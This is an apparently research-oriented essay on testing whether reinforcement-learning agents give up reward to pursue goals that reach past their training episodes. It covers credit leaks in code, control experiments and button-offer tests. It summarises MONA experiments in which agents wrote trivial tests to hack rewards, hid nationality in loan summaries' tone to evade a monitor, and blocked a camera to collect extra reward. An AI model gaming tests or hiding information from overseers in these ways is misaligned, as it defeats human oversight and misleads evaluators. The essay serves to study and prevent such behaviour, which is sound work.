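An agent's sacrifice of reward in one episode is much weaker evidence of a longer-term goal if there is even a small chance that training credited the sacrifice with the later gain without the experimenter noticing. Before testing the agent, the experimenter can reduce this doubt by diagramming the paths by which later reward could affect an update, checking that the code matches the diagram, and then training new agents to see what they learn from the set-up.

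### Drawing the paths

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses *causal influence diagrams* to analyse what a set-up rewards. A decision node stands for the agent's choice, a utility node for a quantity that training tries to increase, and other nodes for anything else that matters. Arrows run from causes to effects. If the agent's choice can change its utility through a quantity X, the agent has an *instrumental control incentive* on X. Everitt and colleagues proved that a diagram with one decision allows such an incentive exactly when arrows lead from the decision through X to a utility node.

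In a diagram of two days in the game of gifts, one arrow runs from today's choice to today's reward. Another runs from today's choice to the gift waiting tomorrow, and from there an arrow leads to tomorrow's reward. Tomorrow's choice also has an arrow to tomorrow's reward. Under per-day credit, today's reward is the only utility for today's choice. The path through the gift ends at a reward that doesn't count, so there is no incentive to leave one. If the return runs on, tomorrow's reward becomes a utility for today's choice as well, and the path through the gift is complete:

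$$\text{today's choice} \to \text{gift} \to \text{tomorrow's reward} \dashrightarrow \text{update of today's choice}.$$

The dashed arrow is the credit link. The rules of the game are the same with or without it, so a drawing of the environment alone can't show what training rewarded. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) likewise note in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* that different training algorithms can lead to different diagrams.

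The diagram is worth drawing again with the whole policy as the decision, which Everitt and colleagues' method also allows, because some training methods, such as population-based training, copy whole policies. A policy that gives today probably also gave yesterday, so a path runs from the policy to yesterday's choice, then to the gift, today's reward and the score that determines which learners survive. The first diagram, with a single action as the decision, has no such path.

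A causal path shows only that an incentive is possible. With a cross-episode discount of 0.05, the path through the gift exists, but giving still lowers the return by 0.5. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't compare the strength of incentives, requires knowing the causal links, and works poorly when those links change over time. An agent may also affect something it has no incentive to control, as a side effect of pursuing something else.

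A path to reward can easily return after designers have removed it, as an example from Everitt and colleagues shows. A recommender rewarded for clicks can earn more of them by changing users' opinions to make users more predictable. To remove this path, Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding the recommender for the clicks that a separate model predicts from users' original preferences. But if someone later retrains that model on users whose opinions the recommender has already changed, the changed opinions affect the predictions and so the reward.

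The person who draws a causal diagram usually assumes which arrows belong in it. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) warn in *Discovering Agents* that mistakes in these assumptions can lead to errors in the safety analysis. They define agents roughly as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. This suggests that we can check a diagram by changing the effect of giving up reward, training again, and seeing whether the behaviour changes.

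### Checking the code

The code may contain paths that the designers never drew, or lack some that they did. The table lists places to look.

| What to check | Error that can create an incentive | Error that can remove one |
|---|---|---|
| End-of-episode flags | A missing flag lets the return run into the next episode | A false flag in the middle of a trial cuts off intended credit |
| Discount | The discount is too close to 1, so distant episodes count almost in full | The discount applies at every step, and a long delay shrinks the later gain to almost nothing |
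| Bootstrapping | The value estimate at the cut-off includes the next episode | The program sets the estimate to zero where credit should continue |
| Memory clearing | Notes or internal state survive a boundary that should erase them | The program erases memory between the episodes of a trial, so early exploration is useless |
| Replayed data | Stored sequences run across a boundary, or pooled old data makes giving look profitable | The store discards the episodes in which the later gain arrives |
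| Score normalisation | The average subtracted from one day's reward includes the next day's | A cap on rewards hides the size of the later gain |
| Shared storage | One run can change the files that another depends on | A clean-up script deletes files before a later episode can use them |
| Choice of saved versions | Developers keep the version that does best in later episodes | Developers keep the version that does best in first episodes |

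Memory that persists between episodes creates an incentive to give up reward for later episodes only if credit also passes between them. In recurrent networks, it can be hard to see whether it does. If the network's internal state carries over and training also backpropagates gradients across the episode boundary, an error in a later episode can adjust how the network computes in an earlier one, even when the return is correctly cut off at the end of each episode.

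Normalisation can also reverse an incentive. Suppose a program averages the rewards of $n$ neighbouring days and subtracts the average from each day's reward. Giving lowers today's reward by 1 and raises the $n$-day total by 9, so it changes today's credit by

$$-1 - \frac{9}{n}.$$

At $n = 2$ this is −5.5, so the updates discourage giving far more strongly than they should. An action that gives up 1 unit of reward today and reduces tomorrow's reward by 10 changes today's credit by $-1 + 11/n$, which is a gain of 4.5 at $n = 2$. The program would teach the agent to sabotage its next day, just as the group average taught runs to spoil one another's files. This incentive disappears once $n$ reaches 11, and with a thousand days in the average the distortion is negligible. If the program instead caps the reward it counts at 1 unit a day, an agent that always gives earns no more than one that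 always takes.

One quick test covers several rows of the table. The experimenter takes a record of two neighbouring episodes, sets every reward and value estimate to zero except for a reward of 1 at the start of the second episode, and runs the program's own credit calculation on it. If credit is supposed to stop at the boundary, every action in the first episode should receive exactly zero. A positive number means that credit is leaking, and its value is the size of the leak. A negative number suggests that an average includes the later reward. The experimenter can check the bootstrapping by repeating the test with a value estimate of 1 in place of the reward.

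Rewards can also be assigned to the wrong actions. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) trained agents with a program that cuts recorded experience into short pieces before each update. Heath included a test that every reward stays with its own time step. If each day in the game of gifts were a single step, shifting the rewards by one place would credit giving with tomorrow's 10 without subtracting today's 1.

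These tests can miss problems that don't appear in a single pass through the credit calculation. A learner may come to expect tomorrow's gift from what it sees at midnight, or correlations between its choices may mislead it. To detect either problem, the experimenter has to let the updates run.

### Fresh learners on a task with a known answer

A new, simple learner has no long-term goal and no habits from earlier training. If it learns to sacrifice reward under the same update rule, the training set-up is the likely cause. One task for this test is Krueger and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma against one's past self. It has an adjustable number, $\beta$, which is how much cooperating immediately changes reward. Their main tests used $\beta = -0.5$. In general, cooperating changes the credited return by $\beta + g$, where $g$ is again the cross-episode discount.

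| Immediate effect of cooperating, $\beta$ | No credit for the next step | Full credit for the next step |
|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | +0.5 | +1.5 |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| −1.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 |

With these three values, the top and bottom rows serve as controls. In the top row, a working learner should cooperate under either credit rule, and one that doesn't is too weak or has had too little training. In the bottom row, it should defect under either rule, and cooperation would point to a fault in the test, such as a reward with the wrong sign. The middle row is the actual test, because it is the only one where the right answer depends on whether the updates credit the next step.

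The new learners should go through the whole training process, including any copying between learners and any choice of saved versions. They should face the same delays, because credit that is negligible over 500 steps may be large over five. A handful of runs isn't enough. If a third of runs show an effect, as with Krueger and colleagues' Q-learners, there is a 13% chance that none of five runs will show it, and about a 2% chance that none of ten will.

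### Four kinds of training

Training on the small task checks the update rule, but the real task may contain paths that the small task lacks. To find them, the experimenter can train agents on the real task in four ways, varying both whether the updates credit later reward and whether an action can affect later episodes. For the game of gifts, the table shows how giving should change the credited return in each case.

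| | Later reward credited | Later reward not credited |
|---|---|---|
| Giving brings tomorrow's gift | −1 + 10g | −1 |
| Giving has no effect on tomorrow | −1 | −1 |

In the bottom row, gifts should still arrive, but at times that the agent's choice doesn't influence, for example by replaying the gifts from another agent's series. Agents in both rows then receive similar amounts of reward and differ only in whether they caused it. Context swapping, which rotates learners among environments, breaks the link between an agent's choices and its later rewards in much the same way. Apart from the two differences under test, the agents should have the same starting weights, instructions, information and amount of practice. LaMer and its baseline, by contrast, differed in how many first attempts they practised as well as in their credit rule.

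Suppose, with invented numbers, that agents in the top row give on 92% of days with credit and 8% without, while those in the bottom row give on 7% and 6%. The difference between 92% and 8% is the effect of credit when giving works. In the bottom row credit makes a difference of only 1 point, so agents don't give more merely because a longer return adds noise or changes the training in some other way. The effect of credit that depends on giving actually working is

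$$(92 - 8) - (7 - 6) = 83 \text{ points}.$$

Now suppose agents in the top right cell give on 45% of days. Their training was meant to penalise giving, yet they give far more often than agents whose gifts have no effect. A random habit would not explain this, because such a habit should appear equally in the bottom row. The updates may credit the gift through a path that nobody found, a correlation may mislead the learner, or the agent may want the later reward for itself. If new, simple learners trained by the same code also give, the first two explanations become much more likely.

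The 8% and 6% also show how often agents give through exploration, error or habit, which is the chance that an agent makes a sacrifice without having a longer-term goal. The earlier calculation assumed this chance was 2%, but here the experimenter can measure it.

### Removing credit but not influence

The experiments in *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) correspond to the top row of the design. MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, is meant to prevent multi-step *reward hacking*, in which an agent earns high reward in a way its designers don't want. The agent's actions still affect what happens later, but each update credits an action only with an immediate reward and an approval score, which is an overseer's judgment of how useful the action will be. *MONA* compares this method with ordinary reinforcement learning, which gives the same rewards but lets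 later ones count towards earlier actions. The boundaries here lie between steps of one episode, but the same method would work between episodes.

Farquhar and colleagues' code collects experience as usual, then cuts it into one-step pieces and adds the overseer's approval before each update. In the diagram, this removes every credit link from a later step to an earlier one. They prove that the agent then has no control incentive on later states or rewards. It still has a control incentive on the approval, so it may try to impress the overseer.

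In the first experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned reward for writing correct tests and for passing them, but not for how well the tests covered the problem. Over ten runs of each method, the model learned under ordinary training to repeat one trivial test ten times. When asked to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already in order and wrote code that returned the list unchanged. It scored well on its own tests but badly on a separate, thorough set. Under MONA, it scored lower on its own tests but better on the thorough set.

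In the second experiment, the model summarised a loan application and then decided from the summary alone whether to accept it. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality always matched the right answer, but the applicant's finances matched it only 70% of the time. A right decision earned +1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. MONA agents scored about 0.4. Ordinary agents scored higher because they conveyed nationality through the summary's tone, describing the same finances more harshly for English applicants than for Welsh ones. When Farquhar and colleagues changed only the stated nationality, the ordinary agents' scores fell sharply and the MONA agents' did not.

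Both results show the effect of credit, but neither hack requires giving up much reward. Trivial tests are still correct, and the ordinary agents almost never triggered the monitor's penalty.

The third experiment is closer to a sacrifice. On a small grid, an agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 per step. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box fall in, so the designers expect the agent to deliver one box. But the agent can deliver two if it first blocks the camera's view with a box. Blocking the camera delays the first reward and adds step penalties. An episode has at most 50 steps, so the penalties can't exceed 0.5, and the second box more than makes up for them. Heath took the final rates from data that Farquhar and colleagues released. Agents with ordinary training blocked the camera and delivered both boxes in 91.5% of episodes and behaved as intended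 in 7.7%. For MONA agents, the figures were 0.0% and 99.9%.

The approval also has to be independent of what the agent's action later causes. In one version of the loan experiment, a frozen copy of the model made a decision from each summary, and the result became the summary's approval score. The updates were still limited to one step, yet the agent again learned to hint at nationality, because its hints changed the frozen model's decision and therefore the score. Farquhar and colleagues warn that a prediction market could cause the same problem. If traders notice the hints and expect a high score, the price rises, and an overseer who bases approval on that price rewards the hints without knowing it.

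A time window longer than one step can also carry credit across episode boundaries, if each action gets credit for the next few steps regardless of which episode they fall in. Rewards beyond the window can matter indirectly, because they shape the agent's later actions, which affect the rewards inside the window. An experimenter who wants no credit to cross between episodes has to end the window at the episode boundary.

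### When no difference means little

Farquhar and colleagues also ran an inconclusive experiment in which two agents competed in a series of auctions, each with the higher spending limit in half of them. The ordinary agents received credit across the whole series, so they could have agreed that the agent with the lower limit would stand aside each time and let the other win for a penny. The MONA agents received credit for one auction at a time, so they had no such reason to stand aside. The ordinary agents sometimes tried to coordinate, and their rewards rose when they did, but they ended up bidding to their limits, as the MONA agents did. Farquhar and colleagues think the learning set-up was probably at fault, because two agents were learning at once over long episodes.

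Credit across auctions created an incentive to sacrifice reward in one auction for the sake of later ones, but the agents trained with it failed to learn to do so. They behaved similarly to agents trained without it, which on its own might suggest that there was no incentive. Comparing the two kinds of training is informative only if at least some of the credited agents learn the sacrifice.

An agent that rarely misbehaves may simply be bad at the task. Heath replaced MONA's ideal approval with scores from a trained classifier, and the best resulting agent never hacked the reward. Incompetence could explain this, since the agent did what the designers wanted only 11.9% of the time and had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments. Most of Heath's trials also used a single run.

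Small learners have the same weakness. A sacrifice by a small learner is good evidence of an incentive, but the absence of one is weaker evidence of what a large model would find. Similarly, only the more accurate of Krueger and colleagues' news recommenders seemed to exploit their users. The details of the task can also matter. In Farquhar and colleagues' grid, when agents needed more boxes to block the camera, the hack appeared only with longer credit windows. An experimenter who uses an easier or harder sacrifice than the real one may therefore misjudge how long the credit window has to be.

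### What pretrained models bring with them

Large language models create the opposite problem, because they start with tendencies from earlier training. In one run of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's score, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality. The ordinary agent still hinted at nationality instead of mentioning it openly. They think the model already tended not to mention nationality, and that this limited what it tried during training. Someone who considered only the reward would have expected the agent to mention nationality openly, and might have looked for a hidden goal to explain why it passed up the extra reward.

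The programming experiment had a related difficulty. The model was already so good at such problems that Farquhar and colleagues told it to act as a "bad programmer", to leave room for training to improve it. They believe this instruction subtly changed what the model explored.

The starting model should go through the same tests as the trained ones. If it already gives up reward on 40% of days and per-day training leaves it at 38%, the model was already making this sacrifice before that training, which barely changed it. The experimenter would then have to look at what the earlier training rewarded.

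It also helps to know how quickly training would remove such a habit. Farquhar and colleagues took an agent that always blocked the camera and trained it further with MONA. It unlearned the hack in about as many steps as a new agent took to learn the intended behaviour. An experimenter could do the same in the game of gifts by teaching a copy of the model to give, without any promise of later reward, and then training it with per-day credit. The copy should start by giving about as often as the original, because a habit that a model follows almost every time fades slowly. If the copy stops giving after 2,000 updates and the original is still giving after 20,000, ordinary habit is a poor explanation for the original's behaviour.

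## Testing how far the trained agent's goal reaches

In the trials used for training, an agent may make the same sacrifices whether its goal is reward within the trial, its goal is reward for ever, or it is acting out of habit. To tell these apart, an experimenter has to offer choices where training didn't determine what the agent would do. The later benefit can be smaller than in training, arrive at a different time or go to someone else, or the sacrifice can take a new form.

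### A button that costs 1 now

Suppose an agent trains on trials of three episodes with a cross-episode discount of 0.6, the value that Jiang and colleagues used for LaMer. At the start of each episode, it can press a button that lowers its reward in that episode by 1 and raises its reward in the next by $b$. It then does an ordinary task, whose difficulty the button doesn't change. A display shows the episode number, the benefit $b$, and whether the boundary ahead is open, meaning the benefit will reach the next episode.

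In episodes 1 and 2, pressing changes the credited return by $-1 + 0.6b$, so training favours it when $b$ exceeds 1.67. Pressing in episode 3 lowers the credited return by 1 however large $b$ is, because the boundary after that episode is closed.

During training, $b$ is always 0, 2 or 4. An agent that values later reward as much as present reward would press whenever $b$ exceeds 1, while the trained objective favours pressing only when $b$ exceeds 1.67. The experimenter deliberately leaves out offers between 1 and 1.67, because they would train the agent out of the behaviour that the experimenter wants to look for.

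Three imaginary agents would behave identically in this training. The *trial maximiser* has the goal of maximising the discounted return of its trial. The *habitual payer* has learned to press this button in episodes 1 and 2 unless the number beside it is close to zero. The *unbounded agent* has the goal of getting as much reward for itself as possible over all time, without discounting. The table shows what each should do when the offer changes.

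| Offer | Trial maximiser | Habitual payer | Unbounded agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit of 1.3 in the next episode of the trial | Refuses | Probably pays | Pays |
| Benefit of 4 after the trial ends, offered in episode 3 | Refuses | Refuses | Pays |
| Benefit of 4, offered in episode 3 of a six-episode trial | Pays | Refuses | Pays |
| Benefit of 4 that goes to another agent | Refuses | Pays | Refuses |
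| Benefit of 4, with an unfamiliar way of paying | Pays | Doesn't pay | Pays |

Only the tests with a small benefit and with a benefit after the trial separate the trial maximiser from the unbounded agent, and neither test alone distinguishes both from the habitual payer. The habitual payer accepts the small benefit, as the unbounded agent does, because 1.3 is closer to the 2 it accepts than to the 0 it refuses. When the benefit comes after the trial, the habitual payer and the trial maximiser both refuse in episode 3.

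Longer trials and unfamiliar payments distinguish the habitual payer from the other two agents, but don't distinguish those two from each other. Sending the benefit to another agent has the same result if the unbounded agent wants reward only for itself. If it wants reward for everyone, it pays like the habitual payer, and only the trial maximiser refuses. An agent might also regard copies with its weights as itself, so it helps to test separately with a copy and an unrelated agent as the recipient.

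The most informative offer combines two changes. In episode 3, with the boundary open, the agent can gain a benefit of 4 by a method it has never used, such as leaving behind a bonus item worth 1. Of the three agents, only the unbounded one accepts the offer. This test works best with language models, which can be given a description of the new method. A small network may ignore an unfamiliar object because it has not learned what the object does.

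### Separating the discount from the limit

Paying for a benefit of 1.3 shows that the agent discounts the next episode less than training did. It doesn't show how far ahead the agent looks. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) makes a similar distinction between how an agent weights delayed outcomes and its *temporal scope*, the bounded stretch of time over which it weighs them at all. The paper writes the value of a reward $r$ at delay $t$ as

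$$V = \lambda(t)\, r.$$

In the button test, the agent should give up reward when $\lambda(t)\,b$ exceeds 1. If $b^*$ is the smallest benefit for which it does so, its weight on that delay is $1/b^*$. The experimenter can find $b^*$ by offering a range of benefits that arrive before and after the trial ends. This reveals two kinds of agent that the first table left out.

| What the agent wants | $b^*$ for the next episode of the trial | $b^*$ for the episode after the trial |
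|---|---|---|
| Reward in this trial, discounted | 1.67 | Never pays |
| Reward in this trial, counted in full | 1 | Never pays |
| All later reward, discounted | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| All later reward, counted in full | 1 | 1 |

If the experimenter only offered 1.3 within the trial, an agent that counts this trial's reward in full would seem to have an unbounded goal, and an agent that values all later reward at a discount of 0.6 would look like a trial maximiser, even though its goal has no end. The offer in episode 3 prevents both mistakes.

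### What the agent has to know

These predictions assume that the agent knows which episode it is in. If it doesn't, it may also pay in the last one, like an agent in the game of gifts that can't tell the days apart. When the updates weight the episodes equally, always pressing changes the average credited return by

$$\frac{2(0.6b - 1) - 1}{3} = 0.4b - 1$$

per episode, which is a gain once $b$ exceeds 2.5.

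The agent also has to know how much reward it gives up by pressing the button and whether the boundary is open or closed. *Learning Not to Learn* (Lange and Sprekeler, 2020) trained agents with memory on a bandit with one safe arm and one uncertain arm, then measured how much they explored by testing them on bandits where the uncertain arm was always worse. Many agents still pulled it, which was reasonable because they hadn't been told it was worse. Likewise, an agent that presses the button without knowing that the boundary is closed may be making a sensible bet.

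To teach the agent what the display means, designers can close the boundary between episodes 1 and 2 in some training trials. The agent should then press only when the boundary is open. But this may also create a habit of pressing whenever the display reads "open", which would carry over to episode 3. An agent with this habit would then act the same as the unbounded agent, which is another reason to combine the open boundary with an unfamiliar way of giving up reward.

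Pressing must also give the agent no useful information. In *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, Rentschler and Roberts (2025) fine-tuned a small language model to play series of bandits and grid puzzles. One version had a cross-episode discount of 0, so updates gave no credit for later episodes. On bandits, this version still explored and did about as well as with a discount of 0.9. It varied its choices at first, then varied them less as evidence built up. Rentschler and Roberts attribute this to an effect like Thompson sampling: the model's value estimates vary with its early history, so always choosing the highest one produces varied choices. On the grids, the model scored 0.408 without credit for later episodes and 0.670 with it, on a scale where random play scores 0 and perfect play scores 1.

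Lin and colleagues found something similar in their maze. After failing the first episode, the ORBIT agent visited an average of 4.69 new positions in the second, compared with 4.11 for the agent trained on single episodes and 1.64 for the untrained model. Training on single episodes therefore accounted for most of the increase in exploration. If pressing the button gave the agent a hint about its next task, the experimenter couldn't tell whether the agent pressed it as an investment or as this kind of exploration. The display should show the exact benefit, and the agent should see the same information whether or not it presses.

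Before the real tests, each agent should be given four control offers in the familiar form. It should give up reward for a benefit of 4 in episode 1. It should refuse a benefit of 0, a benefit of 4 when the boundary after episode 1 is closed, and a benefit of 4 in episode 3 when the boundary there is closed. If it refuses the first offer, it hasn't learned the task, and more training may not help. When Norman and Clune extended training in one of their hard exploration tasks, agents trained with standard methods still learned not to move. With one of these methods, HyperX, reward rose steadily during training only because a bonus for exploring was gradually removed. The rise looked like progress, but that agent also stayed still once the bonus was gone.

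### The closest published tests

As of October 2026, no published experiment appears to have made this set of offers to an agent trained on trials of several episodes. None appears to have tested such an agent with a later benefit that goes to someone else or comes after the trial ends. Several recent experiments cover parts of the design.

*Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2026) asks the model whether a user should take one sum of money now or another later. It combines eight ratios between the two sums, 12 delays and eight scale factors, which gives 768 answers for each condition. The scale factors multiply both sums, which shows whether the model responds to the ratio or to particular dollar amounts. The button test could scale its rewards in the same way. Giving up 10 to gain 13 should produce the same answer as giving up 1 to gain 1.3.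 But the Qwen3 experiment asks for advice about someone else's money. The model gives up no reward of its own, and the experiment didn't train it on trials.

The nearest test for habits is in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), which placed a language-model agent on a grid where it needed a key to open a door on the way to its goal. The agent did this reliably, but when the researchers removed the door, the key still influenced its route, though it no longer had any use. Another grid had two equally short routes with a useless key on one of them, so an agent could favour the key without taking a longer route. An agent that pressed the button out of habit would be drawn to it in the same way, but would give up a reward of 1 each time.

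In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents on grids where the agents' actions could affect how long a run lasted. The reward function favoured agents that were equally likely to bring about each possible length and that did well whichever length occurred. The agents came close to the best possible scores on both measures. This shows that training can remove a preference for longer runs in simple settings, but not how far ahead an agent looks if its training never targeted that preference.

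### How many agents to train

Each trained agent is only one observation of what this kind of training tends to produce, even if an experimenter makes that agent thousands of offers and learns very precisely what it does.

Lange and Sprekeler trained 1,000 networks on the same bandit, varying only the random starting point. When exploring was only slightly better in theory than not exploring, some networks learned to explore and others never tried the uncertain arm. Further from the point where exploring stops being worthwhile, all 1,000 behaved much alike. For the button, this is a reason to train mainly on benefits well away from 1.67, and to expect more variation between agents where the benefit only just outweighs the reward given up.

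Suppose the experimenter trains $n$ agents and makes $m$ offers to each. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the agents' true rates of paying and $w$ is the average variance of a single yes-or-no choice, the standard error of the average rate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{n} + \frac{w}{nm}}.$$

Making more offers to each agent shrinks only the second term. With an average rate of 50%, a $\sigma$ of 25 percentage points and five agents, the standard error is 11.3 points at 100 offers per agent and 11.2 at 10,000. Treating the original 500 offers as independent would give 2.2 points, about a fifth of the correct figure.

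To compare two kinds of training, the number of agents needed of each kind is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{15.7\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2},$$

where $\delta$ is the difference to detect. This gives an 80% chance of detecting it with the usual 5% threshold for significance. The next table assumes the same $\sigma$ of 25 points and includes a small correction for using few agents.

| Difference in rate of paying | Agents needed of each kind |
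|---|---|
| 50 points | 6 |
| 25 points | 17 |
| 12.5 points | 64 |

If agents either always give up reward or never do, as they might near the threshold, $\sigma$ can reach 50 points. Detecting a difference of 12.5 points then takes about 250 agents of each kind, and the share of agents that give up reward is more informative than an average rate.

The experimenter can save some effort by giving every agent both the test offer and a control offer. If the difference between an agent's two rates has a standard deviation of 25 points, 34 agents are enough to detect an average difference of 12.5 points. Rare outcomes need a separate calculation. If none of 29 agents gives up reward after the trial ends, this training is unlikely to produce such agents more than 10% of the time, but a rate of 5% is still quite possible.

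Typical studies use far fewer seeds. Najar and colleagues average over five and plot a band of one standard error either side. With five seeds, such a band contains the true average only about 63% of the time, if the results are roughly normally distributed. A 95% band would be 2.8 times as wide. Five seeds may be enough to show a large gain in performance, which is what the study measured, but would miss a modest difference in how often agents give up reward for the sake of later episodes. Rentschler and Roberts report averages over 1,000 runs on bandits and 100 on grids. If each run is a new test of the same trained model, their confidence intervals don't cover variation between training runs.

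Sixty-four agents fine-tuned from one pretrained language model share everything that model learned beforehand. They are independent samples only of the fine-tuning, so the result applies to that starting model and may not hold for another.

### Trials longer than in training

An agent that gives up reward by pressing in episode 3 of a six-episode trial may have learned to value the return of the current trial, whatever its length, even though its goal may seem to extend beyond its training. Training credited a press in episode 1 with reward up to two episodes later, and here the benefit arrives after only one, so the agent doesn't need an unbounded goal to behave this way.

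The experimenter can answer this objection by making two offers with the same delay. Both come in episode 3 and bring a benefit of 4 in the next episode. One is in a six-episode trial, and the other is in a three-episode trial with an open boundary at its end. An agent whose horizon lengthens with the trial gives up reward only in the longer trial. If the agent gives up reward in both, it either values reward after the trial or fails to detect that the trial has ended, so the checks on what it can detect have to come first.

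Longer trials also allow delays that did not occur in training. In episode 1 of a six-episode trial, a benefit four episodes later has a weight of $0.6^4$, or about 0.13, if the trained discount carries over. A trial maximiser should then give up 1 unit of reward only for a benefit of more than 7.7, while an agent that counts later reward in full gives it up for any benefit above 1. A benefit of 5 would distinguish them, because only the second agent should make the sacrifice.

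It is uncertain whether trained behaviour carries over to longer trials. Lange and Sprekeler warn that a strategy learned for one lifetime may not suit another, and results from agents run past their trained length are mixed.

Grigsby and colleagues report the largest extension across episodes, with a MetaBFM agent trained on trials of three episodes. One task was to find a hidden goal while the wind pushed the agent off course. Training never placed the goal in the upper-left quarter of the map, but when tests placed it there, the agent kept improving for more than 20 episodes. A simulated walking robot, trained on trials of two episodes, also kept improving well beyond two when it had to learn new movements such as crouching. Grigsby and colleagues call such continued improvement rare for meta-RL agents that adapt purely through memory. They suggest it was possible because, in the mode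 they used here, a separate calculation estimates the task's reward from everything seen so far.

That calculation has no built-in end of trial, so it can keep improving as long as new rewards arrive. The agent may therefore do better in episode 20 without having given up anything in episode 3. The result shows that adaptation can continue past the trial length used in training, but leaves open whether a willingness to give up reward for later episodes would also continue.

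DeepMind's AdA adapted for a shorter time. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes agents trained on one to six attempts at a task and told how many they would get. They kept improving in tests of up to 13 attempts, but not beyond. Training on up to 24 attempts, with a longer memory, greatly improved later adaptation.

In *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent performed much worse when it ran past the length it was trained on. One agent was trained on sequences of about ten episodes and another on sequences of about 50, and both then played 50 episodes of a small navigation task. At the tenth episode, the agent trained on short sequences had the higher return, 0.834 against 0.751. By the fiftieth, its return had fallen to 0.532 and its safety cost had risen from 1.148 to 4.664, while the other agent's return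 had risen to 0.980.

Other agents can handle many more steps than they were trained on, though not more episodes. *Learning to Cooperate with Unseen Agent via Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2021) trained agents over 50 steps and found their performance stable over 500. *IterResearch* (2025) describes a research agent that trained with at most 32 rounds per task and could run for 2,048, and attributes this to a working state that stays the same size however long the task lasts.

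Lin and colleagues didn't test ORBIT on more than three episodes, because longer trials wouldn't fit in the model's memory of about 32,000 tokens. They also gave zero reward to any training trial that overran this limit. An agent trained that way might avoid extra actions, such as pressing a button, late in a long trial to stay within the limit.

An agent that stops giving up reward in episode 5 may have a goal that ends with episode 3, or its memory may be failing. To find out which, the experimenter can repeat the control offers throughout the long trial. If the agent no longer refuses an offer with a benefit of 0, or can't report which episode it is in, its refusals don't show how far its goal reaches.

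### Goals that training corrected only within the trial

Training can also make an unbounded goal look bounded. If the designers had included benefits of 1.3 in training, an unbounded agent would have pressed, and each press would have lowered its credited return by 0.22. The agent might then have learned to press within a trial only for benefits of at least 1.67, without its goal changing. It would then refuse a benefit of 1.3 in the test, as a trial maximiser does.

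The offer at the end of the trial can still reveal such an agent. That boundary was always closed in training, so an unbounded agent had no reason to press, and the updates never penalised it for valuing reward beyond the trial. If the experimenter opens the boundary, the agent may press for any benefit above 1. Its $b^*$ would then be 1.67 within the trial and 1 across the end, which means it gives more weight to reward outside the trial. Simple impatience can't explain this, because the delay is one episode in both cases. Most likely, training would have corrected the agent only where it made offers.

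The agent may also have learned never to press in episode 3, since training penalised every press there. In that case, it would refuse the open offer too, whatever its goal is.

To find out how often the tests miss an unbounded goal, the experimenter can try to train agents to have one. One way is to train agents on long, unbroken series of episodes with a cross-episode discount of 1, and then retrain them on the three-episode trials. If the button test can't distinguish these agents from ones trained only on three-episode trials, either the retraining removed the longer goal or the test can't detect it. A refusal from any other agent is then only weak evidence that its goal is bounded. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies a simpler case of training in stages. Its maze agents learn to pursue an object of a certain colour and shape, and some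 of them then learn to pursue a second object. The researchers predict the agents' preferences in unfamiliar settings from a few hidden variables that change in a regular way during training. A similar model could help predict how much of an unbounded goal should remain after retraining.

### Language models and familiar tests

A language model may have read about tests like this one. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) prints an exchange in which a model chose between smaller sums of money now and larger ones later, and the user then asked how it had chosen. The model replied that the questions came from a classic experiment for measuring how much people devalue future rewards. It said that someone with no preference about timing would always wait, but that humans are impatient, so it had estimated where a typical person would switch between the two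 options. A model's account of its own reasoning can be wrong, but this reply shows that the model could identify the test. Its choices may therefore reflect what it learned from economics papers more than any goal of its own.

Disguising the test makes the model less likely to recognize it. The experimenter can replace money with something the task already uses, such as turns or tool calls, and place the offer in the middle of ordinary work. The offer should affect the model's reward as stated, so that the model isn't just answering a hypothetical question. A capable model may still recognize the test, so its refusal remains weak evidence.

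Behaviour left over from pretraining is easier to deal with, because the experimenter can measure it. The experimenter gives the same tests to the model before it is trained on trials, and to a copy trained on single episodes with the same tasks and the same amount of practice. If the original model gives up reward in one episode for any later benefit above 1.2 within the same trial, and still does so after training on trials, then the training hasn't changed its threshold, which may reflect the patience of the people whose writing the model learned from. If the threshold rises to 1.67 in the agents trained on trials but not in the single-episode copies, training on trials probably caused the change.

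The same comparison works for the offer at the end of the trial. The original model might give up reward there 30% of the time. If that rate rose to 70% across several dozen independently trained agents but stayed near 30% in the single-episode copies, it would mean that training on trials had made the model more willing to give up reward for the sake of later rewards that its updates never credited.
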